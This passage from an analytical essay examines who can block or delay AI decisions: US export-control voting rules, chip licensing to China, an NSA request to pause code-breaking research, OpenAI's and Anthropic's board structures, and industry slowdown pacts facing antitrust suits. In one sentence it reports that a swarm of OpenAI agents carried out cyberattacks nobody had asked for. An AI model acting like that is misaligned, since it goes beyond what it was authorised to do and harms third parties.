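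| Approve a trusted buyer | 4 | Any one |
| Withdraw that approval | 3 | Any two |

Both sets of rules favour restriction. Suppose each department is equally likely to vote either way on any proposal, independently of the others. A proposal to restrict a company then has a 31% chance of passing, and a proposal to release one has a 6% chance.

This could backfire in the way Dziuda and Loeper described. A department that thinks a company deserves two years on the list may vote against adding it at all, because Energy or Defense could later block its removal. Companies with many American suppliers are probably the most likely to benefit from this caution.

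The committee's unanimity rule also doesn't make each member a veto player. If Energy alone refuses to release a company, any of the other three members can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which needs only a majority. Energy can then appeal to the Review Board and the President, but on its own it can only delay the release, as the House of Lords can delay legislation.

This committee needs more agreement to delay a decision than most bodies do. It must vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless every member agrees to postpone, so a single department can insist on a vote. If the members cannot reach a majority in time, the matter goes to the next level. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* shows these rules still in force in August 2026.

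### The AI Diffusion Rule

A department that can make a rule without anyone else's approval can usually withdraw it the same way. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to almost every country, with easier terms for 18 close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. Companies didn't have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

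During those four months, the older controls, aimed mainly at China and a smaller group of other countries, were the status quo, but the new rule would apply by default once the period ended. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, which made the older controls the default again.

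The new government didn't need anyone else's consent, unlike the EU institutions that postponed the high-risk AI duties. It was what Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga call a decisive player, as its predecessor had been in January.

The delayed start made the rule easier to withdraw. Suppose a company must spend $10 million on new systems before such a rule begins and $2 million a year afterwards. If the government drops the rule before the company has spent anything, the company saves $18 million over four years. Once the systems are in place, dropping the rule saves it only $8 million. By then, some companies may also be earning money from the rule, for example by building data centres in the countries with easier terms, and they would defend it.

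If the rule had taken effect immediately, the new administration could still have rescinded it, but would have had to lift restrictions already in force and answer for any chips that then reached the wrong buyers. But Biden's officials had a good reason for the delay, since the rule was complicated and companies needed time to adapt to it and comment on it. One can also argue that an administration in its last week should leave its successor free to choose.

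### H200 chips for China

President Trump's approval did not get chips to China quickly. He announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip there, but the Bureau of Industry and Security took five weeks to change its rules, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export such chips to China. Under the new rules, it would judge applications case by case if they met certain security requirements.

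In early February a US national security review was still delaying Nvidia's AI chip sales to China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. Chinese customers were waiting to order until they knew whether they would get licences and on what conditions. By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy, but Nvidia had shipped nothing. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes this partly to American export rules and partly to the Chinese government's security concerns.

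In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). A House committee published the licensing records in November. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau had approved 879,868, about a quarter (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The records cover approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, reports that they are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

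A sale needs a buyer as well as a licence, and a Chinese company may not be able to buy if its government objects. The small number of deliveries therefore doesn't measure how much the American departments obstructed one another.

The dispute within the American government was partly about how fast to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, reports that he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. The rules allow approval over an agency's objection as long as the agency has a chance to appeal, but the objection fails if the agency doesn't appeal within five days. The Defense Department included Tencent,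 Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all approved buyers, on its 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr reports that some buyers were added to that list only after their licences had been approved.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly used delay for the opposite purpose. Sources told Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Lutnick had stalled them. Lutnick has no veto over the President, who can overrule or dismiss him. But his department has to write and publish the curbs, and if it doesn't, a president with many other concerns must notice and press the point again.

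In February, delay kept the chips out of China. In November, after the policy had changed, delay kept the sales going.

### A request from the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks other countries', reportedly asked AI companies to stop research on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making faster progress on it than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

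The press reported the request in December 2026, but the pauses had begun earlier. Anthropic had put its AI code-breaking work on hold in October and Google had effectively stopped in November, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI had also paused.

Unlike a veto, a request does not stop an action if the other party refuses. The Commerce Department can block a chip export over the exporter's objection, but if the NSA asks for a pause and a company says no, the research continues. The pause therefore needed each company's consent, as did the White House's accord with AI companies.

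A company may consent because it agrees with the request. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research, which he called a "huge national security issue". A company may also consent because it fears the consequences of refusing. Suppose it would gain 5 by continuing the research and lose 20 under binding restrictions. If refusing would raise the chance of restrictions by 30 percentage points, the expected loss is 6, and the company pauses. If the increase is only 20 points, the expected loss is 4, and the company continues. A request from an influential enough agency can therefore work almost as well as a veto, at least on companies that deal with that agency. It has much less effect on a foreign laboratory or a small group using a model that anyone can download.

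The NSA was considering firmer measures, including security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, a first look at significant findings, and limits on customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A first look alone would let the NSA object but not stop anything. A compulsory clearance would give a veto to whoever grants it, because a researcher without one could not legally do the work. The government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

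There is a good case for a veto over a company publishing a method that breaks the encryption banks rely on. Publication can't be undone, and Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning favours requiring wide consent for decisions of this sort. But a pause leaves the weaknesses in place, and if someone else finds them first, the companies that paused will have given up time in which they could have helped to repair them.

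The NSA may already be able to block new AI models, as well as make requests of the companies that build them. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, in what he compares to a "secret regulatory regime". If a company can't release a model until the NSA is satisfied, the NSA is a veto player in practice, even if no statute makes it one. Someone who looked only at Congress would miss this and think the government had no say over new models.

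Warner's bill would have written a 45-day review of unreleased models into law. Since Cruz blocked the quick route to passing it, the NSA has continued to examine models without a published time limit or appeals procedure. Companies that export chips can look up both for the reviews they face.

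## Boards of AI companies

Companies still make most of their own decisions about releasing AI models. Suppose one company leaves the decision to a board of five directors. Two want to release a new model, two want to hold it back, and the fifth is undecided and abstains. Neither side has a majority of the board, so the outcome depends on the default rule. The company releases the model if blocking it requires a majority, and holds it back if releasing it requires a majority.

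This need not be rare. If each director independently has a 40% chance of favouring release, a 40% chance of opposing it and a 20% chance of abstaining, the company releases the model 68% of the time under the first rule and 32% under the second.

A casting vote can override the default. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its chief executive could break ties on its board, according to the LessWrong writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. If the chief executive is one of the two directors who want to release the model, their casting vote breaks the tie and the model ships under either rule.

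### Why directors may keep what they all think worst

A board can also fail to act even when its directors agree. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) models directors who vote by majority on whether to replace a policy or a chief executive, knowing they will vote again later on a different alternative. All of them value quality, but they also favour different kinds of candidate, such as insiders, cost-cutters or scientists.

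Suppose three directors can keep a chief executive whose quality is 2 out of 10 or appoint one whose quality is 6. Neither is any director's favourite kind. The person they choose serves for a year, after which the directors choose between that person and one new candidate for the following four years. The new candidate's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. For each director, there is a 30% chance that the new candidate will be her favourite kind, which would be worth an extra 25 points a year to her.

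At the second vote, at most one director will have a favourite, and the other two will pick whoever is better. The favourite can therefore win only by being better than the incumbent, which is easier if the incumbent is bad.

| What each director expects | Keep the chief executive worth 2 | Appoint the one worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality in the first year | 2 | 6 |
| Average quality in each later year | 5.2 | 6.8 |
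| Chance that her favourite gets the job | 24% | 12% |
| Average extra benefit in each later year | 6 | 3 |
| Total over five years | 46.8 | 45.2 |

All three vote to keep the chief executive they think worse. If this were their only vote, all three would appoint the better one.

Donaldson and colleagues measure quality from 0 to 1 and find that the board keeps the worse option when

*pb* ≥ 1/δ + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2,

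where *p* is the chance that a director's favourite kind becomes available, *b* is its extra value to her, δ is the weight she puts on the later period, and *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the qualities of the present option and the alternative. A shorter future makes deadlock less likely. If the later term in the example lasted two years instead of four, the directors would appoint the better candidate.

This condition is hard to meet. On a board of three directors with different favourites, *p* cannot exceed one third. If the later period counts as much as the first, a director's favourite must then be worth more than three times the difference between the best and worst possible candidates. Few directors are likely to care that much, though one who hoped to get the job back might.

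No director in this model has a veto, so veto player theory would predict that the board appoints the better candidate, whom a majority prefers. The mechanism also differs from Dziuda and Loeper's, in which players use their vetoes to protect a policy they like. Here the directors want a chief executive who will be easy to replace. They may even dismiss a good one for that reason, which Donaldson and colleagues call *anti-deadlock*. If the chief executive in the example were worth 6 and the alternative 2, the same calculation would lead all three directors to replace the first with the second.

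The main example Donaldson and colleagues give is Uber, which went without a chief executive for several months in 2017. Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew because the board was "still too fractured". Bloomberg reported a suspicion that Travis Kalanick, a director and former chief executive, wanted a weak successor so that he could return. Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards* adds that everyone seemed to think any candidate would be better than none. The case fits their model of strategic delay, but the directors may simply have wanted different people. Boards seldom publish their votes, so outsiders can rarely tell which explanation is right. In a survey that Donaldson and colleagues cite, 67% of directors said their boards had been unable to decide some issues, but this figure doesn't show why.

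If a majority of directors share the same favourite, deadlock disappears, because they know they will get their way later. But they will appoint their favourite even when someone else would be better for the company. Shareholders do better with a diverse board when directors' biases are small, and with an aligned one when the biases are large. Donaldson and colleagues also find that letting directors choose some of their future colleagues can help, since a director who expects allies has less reason to block a good candidate now. Giving the chief executive this power is dangerous, because he may appoint unbiased or even hostile directors to create a deadlock that keeps him in his job, as Donaldson, Piacentino and Malenko show in an earlier version of the paper.

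### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the votes and the legal authority to remove him, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them and Altman. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

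The staff had a *practical veto*. They could not forbid the decision, but they could make it too damaging to keep. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI at 10 under Altman, 12 under a new chief executive with the staff in place, and 3 under a new chief executive without them. Dismissing Altman would then have made sense only if the chance of a mass departure was below 22%. The directors may have believed it was, but they could hardly have believed so after reading the staff's letter.

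Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to leave believable. Without another job waiting, an employee might protest but then stay to keep a salary. The letter also helped employees act together. OpenAI could have replaced any one of them, so each was safer threatening to leave when hundreds of colleagues had done the same.

Veto player theory could arguably count the staff and Microsoft, because they could bring the company down by leaving, much as the coalition parties that Tsebelis counts can bring down a government. But Ganghof complained that a researcher who adds a veto player whenever a decision fails can explain any outcome.

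One solution is to judge before a decision whether a party would rather leave than accept it, and whether the party's departure would leave the decision-makers worse off than if they had changed nothing. A party that meets both conditions can reasonably be treated as a veto player on that decision alone. OpenAI's staff would meet them on the dismissal of a popular chief executive but probably not on the choice of an auditor. Such veto players are harder to identify in advance than those named in a constitution, because people exaggerate their willingness to leave.

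The staff could not reinstate Altman themselves. The directors had to agree to take him back, and they could have refused and let the employees leave. Each day of uncertainty hurt both sides, which makes those four days look like a short war of attrition. However, the directors may just have needed that long to find out how many employees were serious about leaving.

An independent review later found that the board had dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The crisis is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. Employees who would leave over the loss of a chief executive might stay, or even applaud, if the board delayed a product for good reasons, though they might object if the delay reduced the value of their shares.

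*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concludes only that the real distribution of power in an AI company may differ from the one in its governing documents. The documents are still worth reading because they show who holds formal powers, and a practical veto usually works by changing how one of those people uses theirs.

### Who can stop what at OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it.

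| Who | Power | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides whether a model is safe enough to release | Before release, which needs this decision |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Requires changes to safety measures or halts a release | Can stop a release that the chief executive has approved |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director of the company | Usually after a decision, by replacing the people who can reverse it |
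| Delaware attorney general | Receives advance notice of significant governance changes | Before the change, but notice does not stop it |
| California attorney general | Can try to enforce the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025 | Mostly after a breach |
| Microsoft | Can withdraw cooperation or hire staff who leave | Mostly after a decision it dislikes |

Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses each model's risks and advises the chief executive, who decides whether to release it or delegates the decision. The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In the terms of the five-director example, release is the default once the chief executive approves, so the model is released if the committee is divided or too busy to review it.

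The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that criticised OpenAI's original plan, describes the Foundation as having "approval rights" over safety decisions, including the power to halt a release. A committee whose approval is required can stop a model by doing nothing, but one that can only halt releases has to notice a problem and agree to act in time. If OpenAI has already published a model for anyone to download, an order to halt the release cannot recall the copies.

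The Foundation's power to dismiss the whole company board looks stronger, but it is unlikely to be used because the directors would be dismissing themselves. In October 2025 the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. By Tsebelis's absorption rule, a second board with the same members adds no veto.

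Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Two directors can raise concerns, but they need the support of colleagues who sit on both boards to replace the company's directors.

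Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This lack of intervention is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chief executive who expects the committee to halt a model may never ask to release it. The events of 2023 support Weissman better, because the nonprofit's board openly overruled the chief executive for the only time and had to retreat.

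The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the most influence before OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to avoid a court fight, and the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in exchange for not objecting. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Delaware's attorney general will still get advance notice of significant governance changes, which leaves time to object. But neither attorney general approves individual models, and a lawsuit would probably take much longer than releasing a model.

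Under one of the concessions in the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not financial interests, when it decides safety and security issues. This would help a director who wanted to hold a model back and whose colleagues complained about the cost, though it does not stop a release by itself.

Microsoft cannot remove OpenAI's directors, because the Foundation appoints all of them. Its influence comes from money, contracts and the ability to hire people who leave, as it offered to do in 2023. These may make it a veto player in practice on decisions that would badly damage its investment. It has less reason to oppose a short safety delay, and a dangerous release could also hurt its business.

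### Who can stop what at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a way to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

| Who | Power | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Before or after a decision, but only through the board |
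| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives advance notice of certain actions (under the charter before the share sale) | Before the action, but notice does not stop it |
| The board's nominating committee | Can refuse the Trust's choice for one seat and send the matter to an employee vote | Before the new director takes the seat |
| Founders | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters | Before a shareholder proposal can pass |

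The Trust cannot halt a model directly. It would have to persuade its directors to act, or replace them, and the board would then have to overrule management. Advance notice makes this more practical. According to loops, for example, the company had to warn the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* notes that an earlier charter gave the Trust only five days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting power. Five days is enough time to convene directors but not to find and vet new ones.

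It is also unclear who has the final say on releasing a model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board. The board's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, directors Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If management can release a model without asking the board, disagreement among directors cannot block the release.

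Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a special share with no claim on profits gives the founders their 50.1%, which lets them elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that a majority of the seven founders controls how the share votes. If they cannot form a majority, the share defaults to voting in the same proportions as the ordinary shares.

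The Trust's majority is less secure than its four seats out of seven suggest. The nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one particular seat, or its attempt to remove that director without alleging misconduct, and let employees decide. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They can for this seat, which matters most because without it the Trust and the founders choose three directors each.

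Anthropic's employees have a formal role of the kind that OpenAI's staff had to improvise in 2023. The Trust can learn from a vote whether employees object to a director, instead of guessing how many would resign. But employees usually own shares or hope to, so a body meant to be free of financial interests may need the support of people who have them.

An empty board seat can have the same effect as a lost vote. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. For about five months, the Trust therefore lacked the majority it had a right to. The board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties.

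Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Some suppliers also have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner points out that these rights aren't evidence that any supplier has pressured the company.

Such contracts can still make a board reluctant to wait. Anthropic has to pay about $70.7 billion, or roughly $190 million a day, in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, mostly for computing. Holding back a model would reduce its income but not these bills. The company kept about $117 billion from the share sale, which would cover the bills for more than a year and a half, so for now it can afford a long delay.

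Once most of the founders have left, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, elected in different years. At most three of the seven seats would then come up for election in any one year, so anyone trying to take over the board through elections would need at least two years. The same delay would protect a bad board from shareholders trying to replace it.

### Should a board need broad agreement to act?

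Requiring more votes protects against mistakes. Suppose each of five directors independently judges whether a model is dangerous, is right 80% of the time, and votes accordingly.

| Votes needed to release | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring four votes instead of three is worthwhile when releasing a dangerous model does at least 36 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Requiring five votes instead of four is worthwhile only if it does at least 576 times as much. As with the households' shared road, a majority is probably enough for a minor update, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon may justify a stricter rule. Requiring more votes helps less if directors rely on the same briefing, because they will tend to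 make the same mistakes.

Donaldson and colleagues argue that slow institutions can also prevent anti-deadlock. Under majority rule, directors may appoint a weak chief executive who is one colleague's favourite, because the others can remove him later. If every director had a veto, that colleague could block his removal, so the others would not appoint him. Vetoes do not prevent the appointment when the weak candidate is nobody's favourite, as in the earlier example, because no director would block his removal.

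Broad agreement can also make a decision last. If OpenAI's directors had needed the support of senior staff to dismiss Altman, they would have learned about the opposition before they acted. But they might then have been unable to dismiss him at all, and a chief executive whom the board cannot remove has little reason to be candid with it.

The main objection is that the chief executive decides whatever a divided board cannot. A high voting threshold makes a company more cautious if the directors are voting on whether to release a model, but less cautious if they are voting on whether to halt one. With the same five directors, a committee that needs three votes to halt would miss 5.8% of dangerous models, and one that needs four would miss 26%. A company that wants to be careful should therefore require many votes to release a model and few to stop one, much as American export rules make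 it harder to remove a company from the Entity List than to add it.

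## Agreements among AI companies to slow development

A company that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said development should slow down across the industry. A joint slowdown needs the consent of every company that takes part, and if they can't agree, they keep competing by default.

A company that refuses to slow down can make slowing down a bad choice for the others, even though it can't forbid it. Suppose companies A, B and C are equally advanced. Each one that slows lowers the risk of a disaster, which is worth 2 to each of the three. A company that slows loses 3 if any rival carries on and takes its customers, but only 1 if all three slow.

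| Companies that slow | Payoff to each that slows | Payoff to each that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all three companies slow down, none has a reason to break away, because its payoff would fall from 5 to 4. If C refuses, A and B each still do better by slowing together, which gives them 1, than in a full race, which gives them 0. But either could get 2 by racing while the other slows alone, so C's refusal leads to a full race unless something holds A and B to their agreement.

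C might refuse to slow down because it thinks the danger is small. Suppose it values each company's slowdown at 0.5 instead of 2. If A and B will slow anyway, C gets 1 by continuing and only 0.5 by joining. A and B can change this by agreeing to slow only if C does too. C then has a veto, but using it would bring back the race, which is worth 0 to C, so C joins for 0.5. The condition is risky, because if C valued each slowdown at only 0.3, it would refuse even then, and A and B would lose their partial agreement.

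C would also like to sign and then cheat, because continuing in secret while the others slow down is worth 1 to it. An agreement that includes a reluctant company therefore needs a way to check what each company does.

Companies may also wait for each other to slow first. In the table, a company that slows alone loses 1, so each needs assurance that the others will follow. That assurance would not end the wait if one company could use a slowdown to do safety research that everyone needs. Suppose the research is worth 4 to each company and costs 3 to the one that does it. Each company would then prefer that another do the research, which makes the wait a war of attrition, like the wait for the carpet.

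### The September endorsements

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in a June 2026 blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Both conditions appear in the example of A, B and C.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he believed an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

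Under his three-step plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did, but the limits on progress needed the rivals' consent.

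Within hours of Anthropic CEO Amodei's call for a global slowdown in AI, Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Sam Altman also agreed and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to the Chinese news report *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (华尔街见闻, 2026). Google, whose AI laboratory Demis Hassabis runs, was the fourth company to endorse a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories did so within nine hours.

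Altman made a promise about evaluators that others could check. Agreeing that development should slow was much easier, because it left open how much each company would slow, for how long, and what would happen if one of them didn't. All four could therefore sincerely support a slowdown and still disagree about every version of it.

### Antitrust law as a veto point

AI companies that want to slow development may not be legally free to agree to do so. The Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Nobody has to approve a slowdown in advance, but customers who think it has harmed them can sue, and a court can order the companies to end the agreement. Opponents can therefore block a slowdown even if they have no say in the agreement.

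Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, including a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

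On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and triple damages for an alleged agreement to improve competing products more slowly. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the people who may have lost out are paid subscribers.

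The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails, argue that the companies made their agreement "in public". They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. If a court accepted this, a company that asked for permission and didn't get it would face more legal risk for having asked.

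The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving an agreement, because each company could answer that it expressed an opinion and made its own decisions. The pact alleged in the complaint is also stronger than anything the companies had announced, since none had publicly accepted a common limit on speed. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs if the joint work was about pace, but much less if it was about testing models for safety.

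The threat of an antitrust suit can discourage an agreement even if the suit would probably fail. Suppose a slowdown is worth $4 billion to a company, and losing in court would cost it $30 billion, three times its customers' $10 billion loss. The company should stay out of the agreement if it thinks it has more than about a 13% chance of losing. If damages were not tripled, it could tolerate a 40% chance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter companies from working together on safety, even where their fears are not well founded.

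### Which kinds of pause are most exposed?

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrower agreement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some research, and the others would learn of the failure and pause related work. They would all resume only after putting adequate safety precautions in place.

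Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme. Because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, some versions are much more vulnerable to a lawsuit than others.

| Why a company pauses | Exposure to antitrust law |
|---|---|
| It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, unless the companies have a private understanding |
| It has agreed with its competitors to pause | High, because competitors are jointly limiting what they develop |
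| It shares an auditor with its competitors, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | Also high, although the auditor can keep their secrets apart |
| A law requires it | Low, because the pause does not depend on an agreement |

For a company acting without the government, a public statement that it will slow development is the safest option legally, but also the easiest to abandon. A contract would bind the companies more firmly, but it would give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement, which public statements may not.

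Felstead compares a pause with other ways to collaborate, such as testing each other's models, reporting incidents, pooling computing power and setting common standards. He examines several antitrust concerns, including restrictions on output and the exchange of commercially sensitive information. Joint testing mainly raises the concern about exchanging information, which companies can reduce by limiting what they share. A pause is harder to defend because its purpose is to hold back development.

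American courts judge many collaborations under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Justice Department guidance applies it to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. But the safety benefits of a pause might not count for much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they agreed to slow development because competition makes it unsafe, which is a good reason to ask Congress for an exemption instead of relying on the courts.

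### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that reviews the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

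The accord sets no limit on the speed of development. It is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as telling reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

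The accord came two and a half weeks after the endorsements and set no limit on speed. It may look like a retreat, but it needed more signatures than a slowdown among the four laboratories would have. Nvidia sells the chips that the others use to compete, and Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. When everyone must sign a text, it can go no further than the least willing signer will accept. Amodei, who signed, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

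The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model because of safety concerns. Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI needed no other company's consent to halt the release, and its rivals did not have to do the same.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, although leaving out unwilling parties can make a stronger agreement possible.

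| Event in 2026 | What the companies committed to | What remained only an endorsement or was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay and the replies, 12 September | Access for outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | A slower pace, which four companies endorsed without a common limit |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, all voluntary | Penalties and any limit on speed |
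| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits and the signatures of Google and Meta |

By early December the companies had still not announced a common speed limit. Embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and Amodei (2026) had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

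A law would make the slowdown the default, because companies would have to stay within the limit unless Congress changed it, and no company could undo the slowdown by refusing to join. But the law would first have to get through Congress, where one senator's objection had already stopped several AI bills from passing quickly by unanimous consent.

### A model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a binding common rule could make in an illustrative scenario. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on research that makes models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

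Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer with models that are already dangerous. A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and arriving earlier improves a company's chances of winning it. A company that is a year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time.

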